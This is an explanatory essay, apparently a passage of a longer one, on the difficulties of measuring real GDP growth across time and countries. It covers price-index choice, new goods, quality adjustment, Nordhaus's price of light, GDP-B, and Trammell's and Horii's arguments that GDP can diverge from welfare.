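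Later research has changed some details. In 2014, Crafts took account of evidence that Britain was already more industrialised in the mid-eighteenth century than the earlier studies assumed. With that adjustment, industrial productivity grew somewhat faster than the revision had estimated, though still more slowly than older writers believed. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) again finds a gradual acceleration and no sudden "take-off".

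The choice of price index can also change modern growth figures. British statisticians once used the retail price index to remove inflation from spending figures for 1948 to 1973, but later switched to the consumer price index. According to Crafts, the switch added about 0.3 percentage points to measured annual growth, enough to make the economy's total expansion over those 25 years about 8 percent larger.

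### Comparing very different economies

Comparing two countries uses the same calculation as comparing two years, with the two countries' prices replacing the early and late prices. *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts* (Deaton and Heston, 2010) measures how much the two results differ by dividing the Laspeyres price index by the Paasche price index for each country relative to the United States, using 2005 price data. The ratio also shows how many times larger a country's output looks, relative to America's, at American prices than at its own.

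| Country compared with the United States | Laspeyres divided by Paasche |
|---|---|
| Canada | 1.06 |
| United Kingdom | 1.10 |
| India | 1.61 |
| China | 1.66 |
| Nigeria | 1.78 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 5.1 |
| Tajikistan | 9.6 |

The choice of formula makes little difference for Canada but largely determines the result for Tajikistan. Deaton and Heston think one might reasonably doubt whether the data support comparisons like the latter at all. The ratio in the bread and light example is 46.

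Valuing a poor country's output at a rich country's prices systematically makes it look larger. Haircuts, restaurant meals and domestic service are cheap in India because labour is cheap, and people use a lot of them, so Indian consumption looks much larger at Italian prices than at Indian prices. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. Some methods make poor countries look better off because they value every country's output at one set of world prices, which resemble those of a fairly rich country.

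Deaton and Heston consider Fisher-type indices arguably the best compromise. But if a separate Fisher index is used for each pair of countries, the results may be inconsistent. Comparing Thailand with Botswana directly can give a different answer from comparing each with Peru. A common solution is to average the indirect comparisons through all the other countries, much as chaining compares two years through the years between them. The comparison of Thailand with Botswana then depends partly on prices in other countries.

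Price indices also have a theoretical problem. An index has a clear meaning as a measure of the cost of living if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions. Deaton and Heston point to more than 150 years of evidence that rich and poor people divide it differently, so they treat international price indices as statistical averages, not measures of welfare. If all prices were the same in Moscow and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, they would say the two cities had the same price level, even though keeping warm makes life in Moscow more expensive.

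Some of these doubts would remain even with a better formula. Diewert (2010), in *Comment on Understanding PPPs and PPP Based National Accounts*, lists two other problems that Deaton and Heston identify: weak national data on what people spend, and products that are common in one country and rare in others. New price data can also change the results greatly. The World Bank's 2007 tables put GDP per person in 2005 at $6,757 for China and $3,452 for India. A year later, after a new price survey, the 2005 figures were $4,088 and $2,222.

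According to Deaton and Heston, comparisons between countries become less reliable as their economies differ more, for essentially the same reason that comparisons with the past become less reliable the further back one goes.

### The Maddison Project's benchmarks

The Maddison Project has to compare incomes across distant countries and distant years. It starts with each country's income in a benchmark year and extends it backwards using that country's own growth rates, so nobody has valued the goods of 1820 one by one at 1990 prices.

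According to Asterisk, the paper behind the latest release states that this method assumes relative prices in every country stay fixed over time. In the bread economy, light would always cost ten times as much as a loaf. The assumption is plainly false over two centuries, and the choice of benchmark determines where the resulting errors occur.

Lowering a country's benchmark lowers all its earlier incomes by the same proportion. The country's own growth rate would not change, but world growth would, because the country would count for less in the total. A cut as large as the one in the World Bank's figure for China would reduce a medieval income of $450 to about $270, far below the $400 that Maddison considered necessary for survival. Either the new benchmark or the growth rates would then have to be wrong for the distant past.

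Bolt and van Zanden tested three approaches to estimating incomes before 1940: the 1990 benchmark, the 2011 benchmark, and a method from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts in comparable prices, that combines benchmarks from several years. They wanted the best anchor for historical incomes when used with the growth series, and chose the oldest benchmark, 1990. One reason to prefer it is that prices had two decades less to diverge from those of the past by 1990 than by 2011.

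The added benchmarks anchor the series at more dates and put the project partway between using a single benchmark and using several. But no comparable price survey exists for 1820, let alone for AD 1.

### Does GDP mostly track what technology left alone?

Real GDP measured at recent prices gives very little weight to goods that have become very cheap, even in the years when they were expensive. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) concludes that real GDP growth mostly reflects the goods that technology changed least.

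Real GDP in the United States has grown about sixfold since 1960. But he has a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection, and he guesses that the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. If that is right, GDP measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

Wentworth explains this with an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, all priced at $1 per unit. The price of brass then falls tenfold and its output rises fivefold, while apples stay the same. Output grows threefold at the early prices but only 1.36-fold at the late ones. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to transistors, whose price he says has fallen at least a trillionfold since 1960. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, and things that are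 still expensive, such as housing, dominate the total. In *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), he makes the same point about electronics. They account for nearly all growth since 1984 at 1984 prices, but at today's prices they account for almost none of the growth before about 2004.

Wentworth concludes from this that GDP could look smooth even after a sudden jump in technology, because statisticians would value output at prices from after the jump. He is replying to people who expect AI to advance smoothly because GDP has grown smoothly through many earlier inventions.

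The official American series, however, has used chaining rather than recent prices since 1996, and the sixfold figure is itself chain-weighted. In a review below the post, a reader relays a comment that nearly all OECD countries have adopted chaining too. Wentworth mentions the American switch in the post, and says he experimented with chaining and found much the same result for long-run growth.

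Whether Wentworth is right depends on how spending responds to the lower price. In the bread and light example, chained growth is 3.7-fold. Light, the revolutionised good, contributes slightly more of that growth than bread does, even though its price fell 500-fold and it never took more than a tenth of spending. But suppose people had wanted only 10 units of light in the last year instead of 1,000. Spending on light would have fallen from $10 to 20 cents, and with steady change the chained index would show growth of about 2.1-fold, barely more than the growth in bread. Wentworth's claim holds for goods like this, on which people end up spending almost nothing.

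One can also argue that such goods should count for little. If a household spends a tenth of its income on light and wants no more of it, a thousandfold fall in the price of light lets it buy about 11 percent more of everything else, and a trillionfold fall adds almost nothing to that. Similarly, the first computers did work that was worth a fortune to their owners, while most of today's transistors do things that nobody would have paid 1960 prices for. But today's price understates what people gain from the most valuable uses, so late prices don't accurately measure benefit either.

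Wentworth accepted part of this in an update. He agreed that GDP at 1960 prices would be a poor measure of how much people benefit, but still thinks it shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, and so how strange the future might look to people now. It is a reasonable rough indication of technical change, but it fails as a measure of income because Americans in 1960 could not together have paid a hundred times their income for electronics.

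Wentworth's argument also implies that moderate progress across the economy can raise measured growth more than spectacular progress in one part of it. Suppose apples and brass had both halved in price, and people had bought 50% more of each. Output would have grown 1.5-fold at either year's prices, more than the 1.36-fold growth that a tenfold fall in the price of brass alone produced at late prices. Wentworth cites the writer Jason Crawford, who argues that nearly every major industry advanced quickly a century or two ago, while in recent decades only information technology has. If he is right, slower GDP growth in rich countries reflects a real change in how widely technology is improving what people buy, though it is a poor measure of progress in computing.

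## How should goods that did not exist before be counted?

New goods are a problem even for a chain-weighted index, because they have no earlier price. Statistical offices usually calculate price changes only from goods on sale in both periods, so the arrival of a new good has no effect on the index.

Price indexes tend to add new goods late. The economist Robert Gordon reports in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* that the Sears mail-order catalogue offered room air conditioners from 1952, but the US consumer price index (CPI) left them out until 1964. New products usually fall in price fastest in their first years, so an index that adds them late misses much of that fall. It then overstates inflation, which makes measured real growth too low.

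### The price at which nobody would buy

In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a good that doesn't exist yet as one that is too expensive, since people buy none of it in either case. The statistician gives it an imaginary earlier price, called the reservation price, that is just high enough that nobody would have bought any. When the good goes on sale, the statistician records a fall from the reservation price to the actual price in the price index.

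Suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 loaves of bread at $1 each. Radios then go on sale at $2, and people buy 10 radios and 80 loaves. The price of bread and total spending are unchanged, so adjusting spending by the price of bread shows no growth. But if the reservation price of a radio was $6, the new purchases would have cost $80 + $60 = $140 at the earlier prices, which is 40 percent growth. Growth is zero at the later prices, and the Fisher index gives 18 percent.

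With a reservation price of $10, the Fisher index would give 34 percent, and with $50 it would give 141 percent. Nobody can observe the reservation price, because nothing sells at it, so economists have to extend a demand curve beyond the prices people have paid. The result depends on how they extend it.

Robert Feenstra's method, from 1994, doesn't require an estimate of the reservation price. Instead it needs a number *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people swap one good for another. If old goods keep a share *s* of spending after the new ones arrive, real income is higher by the factor

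(1/*s*)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

In the radio example *s* is 0.8, so real income rises by 25 percent if *σ* is 2, but by only 6 percent if *σ* is 5. The method assumes that some people would buy the good however high its price, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find implausible.

Broda and Weinstein measured the effect of products entering and leaving the market in a large part of the US economy. A cost-of-living index that allows for this turnover rises 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than a fixed-goods index like the CPI. Over a century, a gap of that size would more than double total measured growth.

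### How statistical offices adjust for quality

Many new products are improved versions of old ones. Statisticians often use the matched-model method, which compares prices only between identical items. This keeps quality constant, but it misses any price change that happens when one model replaces another.

The hedonic method can compare models that differ. It estimates statistically how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as a computer's memory, then calculates how the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed. Hedonic indexes for computers usually fall faster than matched-model indexes, because a new computer tends to offer more for the money than the one it replaces.

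Gordon found the reverse for women's dresses in the Sears catalogue. Between 1914 and 1988, his matched-model index rose by 0.75 percent a year, the CPI for dresses by 2.4 percent and his hedonic index by 3.7 percent. From 1978 to 1979, the matched-model index relied on a single dress, sold in two ranges of sizes, whose price had risen 4.5 percent. The hedonic index used 116 observations and rose 27 percent. Most new models differed only in details such as a moved pocket or a replaced zip, and Gordon concluded that the quality of dresses had barely changed since 1914. He estimates that the CPI understated clothing inflation by 1.5 to 2 percent a year between the Second World War and 1988, which means that official figures overstated real growth in clothing.

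Hedonic methods work poorly when a product's characteristics keep changing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics ruled them out for smartphones for years because each generation had features that the previous one lacked. Britain began making hedonic adjustments for smartphones in 2011 and the United States in January 2018, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

### Nordhaus and the price of light

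In the 1990s William Nordhaus tried to find out how inaccurate price indexes had become over two centuries. He chose to study light because people have always wanted it and it can be measured in the same unit whatever produces it. He could then track the price of light instead of the prices of candles, oil and electricity.

Nordhaus made some of the measurements at home. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. He then filled a Roman terracotta lamp with sesame oil. According to Asterisk, 60 ml of oil burned for 17 hours. The next table shows how much light each source gives for the energy it uses. The figure for the candle of 1800 is from Asterisk, and the others are from HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*.

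| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 0.075 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

The candle of 1800 was about 25 percent more efficient than the Roman lamp, while the fluorescent bulb was about 900 times as efficient as the candle. Nordhaus then calculated how long an average worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, the amount an old 60-watt bulb gives in about 70 minutes.

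| Date | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1890 | 0.133 hours (8 minutes) |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours (0.4 seconds) |

In NPR's *The history of light* (2019), Nordhaus says a day's wages in ancient Babylon would light a room for "maybe 10 minutes". The price of light in hours of work fell about 11-fold between the Paleolithic and 1800, then 45,000-fold by 1992. Better devices account for a factor of about 900 in the later fall, and rising wages relative to the price of energy account for the remaining factor of 50.

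A conventional index misses most of this because it follows the prices of lamps and fuel. When a household replaces candles with a bulb, the index does not count the extra light. But light is a small part of what people buy, so Nordhaus had to make assumptions about everything else. He assumed in his low-bias case that most goods improved at an ordinary pace, and in his high-bias case that a larger share of them improved as light had.

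Official figures show that American real wages rose 13- to 18-fold between 1800 and 1992. If price indexes overstated inflation by 0.5 percent a year (the low-bias case), real wages rose about 40-fold, and if the error was 1.4 percent a year (the high-bias case), they rose 190-fold. The measurements of light are good evidence that the error can be huge for one product, but they are little help in judging which case is nearer the truth, because that depends on how many other goods resemble light.

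### De Long's factor of four

De Long's adjustment to world GDP follows Nordhaus's argument but doesn't use his figures for light. De Long writes that he would be "extremely unhappy" to receive his present income if he could spend it only on things people already made before 1800. Under Maddison's method, such a restriction counts as no loss.

To estimate the loss, De Long draws on models in which real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to goods that did not exist in 1800. If each good gets a similar amount of spending, there are now four times as many goods as in 1800. He therefore multiplies growth in output per head since 1800 by four, a choice he calls "somewhat arbitrary".

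The adjustment raises the growth of world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. The result is sensitive to the share of spending on new goods. The adjustment would multiply growth by three if that share were two-thirds, and by ten if it were nine-tenths.

The factor also depends on how much people value variety. Feenstra's formula gives De Long's factor of four when *σ* is 2, but two when *σ* is 3 and 1.4 when *σ* is 5. Total growth since 1800 would be about 118-fold with a factor of two and 83-fold with a factor of 1.4. De Long offers no evidence for one value of *σ* over another.

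His tables spread the adjustment evenly over the years after 1800, adding about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which falls between Nordhaus's low and high cases. They add nothing before 1800, even though bread, pottery, glass and printed books were all invented before then. The preferred series therefore exaggerates growth in the industrial era relative to the farming era, and the unadjusted series is fairer for comparing the two.

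### Incomes too low to live on

Large corrections also make people in the past look impossibly poor. Charles Hulten raised this objection when Nordhaus presented his estimates, and Gordon illustrates it with numbers. If real wages rose 190-fold, the median American household in 1800 lived on $143 a year at 1992 prices. That is 39 cents a day, enough to buy only 1.3 pounds (0.6 kg) of potatoes.

Gordon then extends the high-bias rate back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, assuming that official figures would show no growth before 1800. This gives an annual household income of $5.59, enough to buy less than an ounce of potatoes a day. Yet the people in Bruegel's paintings often look well fed and well clothed. Even the low-bias case is hard to believe. It implies an annual household income of roughly $700 in 1800, which would buy about six pounds of potatoes a day,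 enough calories for about one adult.

De Long's preferred series has the same problem. It puts average income between $89 and $143 a year at every date up to 1500, well below Maddison's subsistence income of $400.

One explanation is that the error in price indexes has changed over time. *Estimating Real Income in the United States from 1888 to 1994* (Costa, 2001) estimated this error from the share of family budgets spent on food. This share falls as people get richer, so if it falls more than the growth in official incomes can explain, real incomes have probably grown faster than the official figures show.

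| Period | Amount by which the CPI overstated inflation, per year |
|---|---|
| 1888 to 1919 | −0.1% |
| 1919 to 1935 | 0.7% |
| 1960s | 0.4% |
| 1972 to 1982 | 2.7% |
| 1982 to 1994 | 0.6% |

If the price index had no error before 1919 and an error of 1.4 percent a year afterwards, real wages rose 36- to 50-fold between 1800 and 1992, close to Nordhaus's low-bias case. Gordon adds that the index must have understated inflation for some important goods at some point, and gives clothing and rent as examples.

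The other explanation is that the corrected figures may not show how badly people lived in the past. People who spend nearly all their income on food gain little from being able to buy a laptop, while richer people gain a lot. A correction that multiplies everyone's income by the same factor ignores this difference because it assumes homothetic preferences. A modern person may want four times the income to put up with only the goods of 1800, but that doesn't mean someone in 1800 lived as badly as a person with $195 a year at modern prices, who would starve.

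Correcting the modern figure instead avoids such tiny incomes. De Long's unadjusted series puts average income at $722 in 1800 and $6,103 in 2000. Multiplying only the 2000 figure by four gives about $24,000, a rough guess at what the average person in 2000 would need to be as well off if only the goods of 1800 were for sale. Growth is the same 34-fold as in his preferred series, but the income for 1800 is no longer too low to live on. However, large corrections make modern incomes enormous. Asterisk calculates that American GDP per person comes to $483,550 in 2011 dollars in Nordhaus's high-bias case.

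### GDP-B

Economists can value a good that people use today by asking how much users would need to be paid to be as well off without it. GDP-B, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in final form in 2025, does this for new and free goods. Its simpler version adds that amount to the year's GDP. Removing inflation in the usual way then gives real growth.

Researchers recruited 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017 to measure how much they valued the site. Each user received one of twelve offers, from $1 to $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. The researchers carried out the choices of one participant in every 200 and checked remotely that those who had accepted stayed off the site. Because the offer might be real, participants did best by answering honestly. The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month, or about $506 a year.

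The United States had 202 million Facebook users in 2017, so the addition to GDP is about $102 billion:

$506 × 202 million ≈ $102 billion

Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the addition for that year was zero. Including Facebook raises real growth between 2003 and 2017 from 28.8 to 29.5 percent. The second version of GDP-B uses a reservation price, and its result depends heavily on how one estimates that price.

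| Treatment of Facebook | Reservation price per year, in 2003 dollars | Real growth per year, 2003 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in official GDP | – | 1.83% |
| Compensation added to GDP | not needed | 1.87% |
| Twice the median value | $780 | 1.84% |
| Demand line without the $1 and $1,000 offers | $2,152 | 1.91% |
| Demand line with all offers | $8,126 | 2.20% |

Facebook therefore adds between 0.01 and 0.37 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get their range of 0.05 to 0.11 points from the compensation method and the $2,152 estimate, averaged without compounding. They left out the extreme offers because a few careless answers could distort the line. But more than a fifth of the participants valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month, so those offers also contain information about the people who value it most.

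The researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest payment they would accept to go without their smartphone cameras for a month. A lottery decided whose answers would be carried out, and anyone paid to give up their camera had it covered with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median value was €68.13 a month, with a 95 percent range of €34 to €137. The cameras in leading phones cost only $20 to $35 to make.

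In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting the cameras would add 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, although the draft's abstract and conclusion give a figure about three times as large. Even the lower figure comes from applying students' answers to 12 million people.

### What the answers are worth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that people ask for more money to give up Facebook when the offer is real than when it is hypothetical. This is the opposite of a common worry about surveys, that people name large sums when no money is at stake. But a high price may partly reflect habit. The researchers cite work that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control, and some users might be glad to use it less. The price also assumes that a person leaves while their friends stay, and each person would miss less if everyone left together.

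The total also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. Since more than a fifth of users valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month, the mean must be above $200, about five times the median that GDP-B uses. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the mean value of generative AI tools in 2026 is $124.50 a month and the median is $11.40. Using the median limits the effect of careless answers, but multiplying it by the number of users doesn't give the total value they receive.

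Adding up the surplus from many goods can introduce further errors. In 2025, Brynjolfsson presented preliminary results that put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month, about 18 percent of average American income. The method allows for substitution within a category, such as between two map services, but not across categories. The sum counts value twice when two goods are useless without each other, because people will demand the full value of both to give up either. It is too low when each good can replace the other, because people will accept little money to give up just one.

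Some economists object that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay according to the number of viewers, not how much each viewer values the service. A more serious criticism, from the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), is that every good gives its buyers some surplus, but GDP-B has so far included it for only a few. Adding Facebook's benefits is bound to raise growth, but if people have come to value some other goods less, those losses are not counted.

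The same imbalance affects comparisons with the past. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't correct for earlier omissions because nobody ran such experiments when radio and television arrived. In a 2010 talk, *Price Index Bias in the 20th Century for the United States*, Gordon described past improvements in living standards, such as larger and better homes, that no statistics include, Maddison's among them. If official figures have always missed a similar amount, correcting them would raise growth in every period and leave the trend much the same.

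Growth missed by the official figures could help explain the recent slowdown in the United States. *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2017) reports that growth in GDP per head fell from 2.3 percent a year in 1995–2006 to 1.5 percent in 2010–2015. Hulten and Nakamura propose an "expanded GDP" that adds what people would pay for free information, but they don't try to settle how much growth the official figures miss. *Accounting for Innovations in Consumer Digital Services* estimates that better digital services added 0.6 percentage points a year to American growth in the decade to 2017, which is most of the 0.8-point fall. But this would explain the slowdown only if the official figures had missed much less in the earlier period. Costa's estimates of the error don't rise steadily, and the largest is for the 1970s, before most people had a computer.

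## Can better technology go with slower GDP growth?

GDP-B and similar measures are meant to add value that official figures leave out. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that real GDP has a deeper fault, which would remain even if statisticians knew every price and quantity at every moment. He imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two possible futures has happened, and thinks we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

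### When GDP growth equals growth in welfare

Over a short period, real growth is the average of every good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending:

*g* = Σ (*σ* × *g*ᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is the growth in the quantity of one good and *σ* is that good's share of spending. If bread takes 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more bread adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. The formula gives a chain-weighted index whose links are so short that prices don't change within them. Trammell applies it to consumption, which equals GDP in an economy that consumes everything it produces.

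The index has a clear meaning if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so that a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. A number *U* can then rank collections of goods, and it doubles when every quantity doubles. Because *U* only ranks collections, doubling it doesn't mean that anyone is twice as happy. Shoppers buy each good until its price matches what a little more of it is worth to them, so a good's share of spending equals the percentage by which *U* rises when people get 1 percent more of that good. Adding up over all goods shows that *g* is the growth rate of *U*.

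*U* depends only on what people consume now, so the order of events doesn't matter. If growth in one good adds 1 percent to real consumption this year and growth in another adds 2 percent next year, the total is about 3 percent, and swapping the years wouldn't change it. Without homothetic preferences, the total might depend on the order, because having plenty of one good can change how much people spend on the other.

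Economists often build this assumption into their models. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), consumers in every country have the same homothetic preferences, which makes welfare proportional to world GDP. In one of its examples, a negative shock of 10 percent hits a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending. Multiplying the shock by the spending share gives a loss of 2 percent of GDP, close to the 2.2 percent from the full calculation.

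Family budgets have long shown that real preferences are not homothetic. Trammell distinguishes this problem from the more familiar complaints that GDP omits unpaid housework, free software, leisure and health. Statisticians could in principle price these and include them, but that would only improve the measurement of *U*, a number that does not exist when preferences are not homothetic.

### Food and string quartets

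In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell describes an economy that produces only horses, loosely based on the Golden Horde, a Mongol khanate. Doubling the herd doubles consumption, so an infinite herd would make consumption infinite. But there is a limit to how much people can benefit from horses, and Trammell thinks even an infinite number would be worth less to them than what a middle-class American consumes today.

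His main example gives every good a ceiling of this kind. At first the economy produces only food, which grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are established their number grows by 1 percent a year. A simple version of Trammell's formula puts the benefit from *c* units of a good at

*c* / (1 + *c*)

One unit gives half the greatest possible benefit, and nine units give 90 percent. Welfare is the sum of the benefits from food and quartets. Suppose quartets arrive when people have one unit of food, and quartet production quickly reaches one unit.

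| Time | Food | Quartets | Share of spending on quartets | GDP growth per year | Welfare | Welfare if nobody had invented quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before quartets | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Just after | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 years later | 11 | 1.6 | 76% | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 years later | 132 | 2.7 | 96% | 1.1% | 1.72 | 0.99 |
| 200 years later | 17,293 | 7.3 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.88 | 1.00 |

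People are better off with quartets at every date, but GDP growth falls towards 1 percent, when it would have stayed at 5 percent without them. Food becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on it, and its fast growth adds little to GDP growth. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) presents the example as a case of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards goods whose production improves slowly.

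A perfect index would show GDP rising 3.5-fold as production of quartets goes from zero to one unit, a kind of gain that official figures mostly miss. Real GDP then grows 7.3-fold over the next century, for a total increase of about 26-fold, compared with 132-fold if nobody had invented quartets. So GDP ends up lower in the better world even when the index fully counts the gain from the new good's arrival.

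### Two routes to the same place

Now suppose that the quartets disappear after those hundred years, leaving people with 132 units of food and nothing else. The economy has lost a good that took 96 percent of spending, and real GDP falls by a factor of about 330, to 8 percent of its level before the quartets arrived. In a world that never had quartets, the economy would produce the same 132 units of food, but real GDP would have risen 132-fold.

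This is path dependence. Gaining the quartets raised GDP relatively little because food was still scarce and valuable, but losing them lowered it far more because by then almost all spending was on them.

Trammell and Jones think it doesn't help to reply that GDP is supposed to measure production and not welfare. Path dependence is a good reason to agree. The two economies had the same production as each other at the start and at the end, yet one index shows output rising 132-fold and the other shows it falling by 92 percent.

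In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell makes the same point about the United States. He imagines a second version of the country that is identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where things happened in a different order in between, with the iPhone appearing in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless everyone has the same homothetic preferences and those preferences never change, measured real growth between the two dates could be any figure, depending on the history in between. Trammell therefore says that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replies that physicists also use quantities that can depend on the route taken, such as the work done in a process.

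Ho's comparison is fair. A growth rate describes the path an economy took, so it can't by itself show how much the economy differs between the start and the end. However, Trammell's "any number" covers every conceivable history, and the plausible histories might give much more similar numbers.

### Every good explodes, but GDP growth is constant

Technology for making every good can even accelerate without limit while GDP growth stays constant. Trammell shows this with an endless sequence of goods that become free one after another, at a steady pace. When a good is *i* periods from becoming free, the economy's productivity at making it is 1/*i*, so productivity rises along a hyperbolic curve. As with food, people can get only a limited benefit from each good.

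Goods past their date are free, and people have as much of them as they want. Goods more than one period from their date are too expensive to buy. All spending therefore goes to goods that will become free within the next period, and people buy −ln *i* units of each. The next table shows one good as its date approaches.

| Periods until the good is free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth rate per period | Weight × growth |
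|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

Near the end, the good's growth rate approaches infinity, but its share of spending shrinks just as quickly. So GDP grows at a constant rate of 400 percent per period, or 2 percent a year if a period lasts 200 years.

Trammell suggests thinking of the goods as books. Anyone with a browser can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of that book has in effect already exploded. People spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of the *Tales*.

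He tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been nearly constant since birth rates fell. He cites work by the economist James Bessen showing that major categories of goods take a growing share of spending as they become more abundant, then a shrinking share once people have nearly enough. If so, GDP growth at any time mostly reflects goods in the middle of this progression, which are cheap enough for many people to buy but not yet so cheap that they add little to GDP.

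### Horii's steady trickle of new goods

Most growth theories explain exponential GDP growth by assuming that something else grows exponentially, such as the number of goods or their quality. Horii (2025) shows in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that adding a constant number of new goods each year can be enough for GDP to grow exponentially.

In his simplest example, one new medicine appears every period. It costs 2 when new, 1 in the next period and nothing afterwards, because free generic versions replace it. People use one unit of it at first, then two, then three. Spending in each period is therefore 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. To calculate real growth, Horii values the previous period's output at current prices. People then used one unit of the medicine that now costs 1, and everything else they used is now free, so that output is worth 1. Going from 1 to 4 is growth of 300 percent, and this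 repeats every period. Yet people gain only one new medicine each time and never use more than three units of any medicine.

Horii's full model replaces these extreme numbers with gradual improvement. Each good improves fastest when it is new, and the improvement slows towards zero as it ages. Long-run GDP growth is

*g* = *β* × (*ψ* − *ε*) / (1 − *ε*)

where *β* is how fast a brand-new good improves, *ψ* is how much a good's past improvements help with further ones, and *ε* is how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. In one of Horii's illustrations *β* is 4 percent a year, *ψ* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.8, so GDP grows by 2 percent a year for ever. A good that is a century old improves by 2.9 percent a year in that economy, and one that is a thousand years old by 0.8 percent.

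The formula doesn't include the number of new goods per year. If research becomes 10 percent more productive, the economy from then on invents 10 percent more goods each year than it otherwise would, but GDP growth rises only for a while before returning to 2 percent. The extra goods add to output, but over time they also raise the total that growth is measured against.

Horii also asks how much more money people would need today to be as well off as people in the future. This amount grows faster than GDP, and with the numbers above it becomes infinite in less than 200 years. After that, no income would make up for being limited to today's goods. Trammell and Jones give the historical example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich banker who died of an infection in 1836.

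In another version of the model, GDP can grow without people becoming better off if they simply tire of old products and want newer ones, as with fashion. Marketing that makes new products look more attractive would also raise GDP growth, even if the attraction is an illusion. Horii still thinks GDP growth captures an important part of the gain from new and cheaper goods.

### Why rich countries are still better off

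This seems at odds with everyday experience, in which higher GDP usually goes with better lives. Trammell explains the connection with a longer list of goods. Output of food grows by 5 percent a year, quartets by half that rate, haircuts by a third of it, and so on. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. Spending always shifts toward the slowest-growing good, so an economy that invents *n* goods ends up growing by 5/*n* percent a year.

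| Goods invented | Long-run GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

Across these possible futures, more inventions always mean better lives and slower GDP growth. But anyone studying this world would still find that GDP tracks prosperity. At any date, countries with higher GDP can buy more of the goods that exist. If bad weather cuts all production by 10 percent in some years, GDP is low in those years. Later centuries have both higher GDP and better lives than earlier ones, because production keeps rising and people keep inventing new goods.

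Evidence from many countries and many years is therefore a poor guide to a choice between technologies. In a world like this one, a government that picked research projects by their effect on GDP growth would ban the haircut. Trammell thinks the connection between GDP and prosperity across possible futures is weak over periods of 20 years or more, though he doesn't claim that the real world is as perverse as this example. He doesn't try to estimate the connection, because nobody could agree on how likely each future is.

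### Do new goods really grow more slowly?

The quartets slow GDP growth only because their production improves more slowly than food production. Production of many recent inventions has instead improved quickly. Trammell acknowledges that semiconductor output has grown much faster than output of musical performances.

He gives two reasons why new goods might still slow growth. If a fixed number of researchers has to improve more goods, each good gets less attention. And if producers learn mainly by producing, they learn slowly while a good is expensive and few people buy it. The second reason is doubtful as a general rule, since new products often fall in price fastest in their first years, and Horii's model assumes that they improve fastest then. So there is little evidence that invention has usually reduced growth. There is better support for the weaker claim that faster invention need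 not raise growth, because Horii gets that result even though he assumes the newest goods improve fastest.

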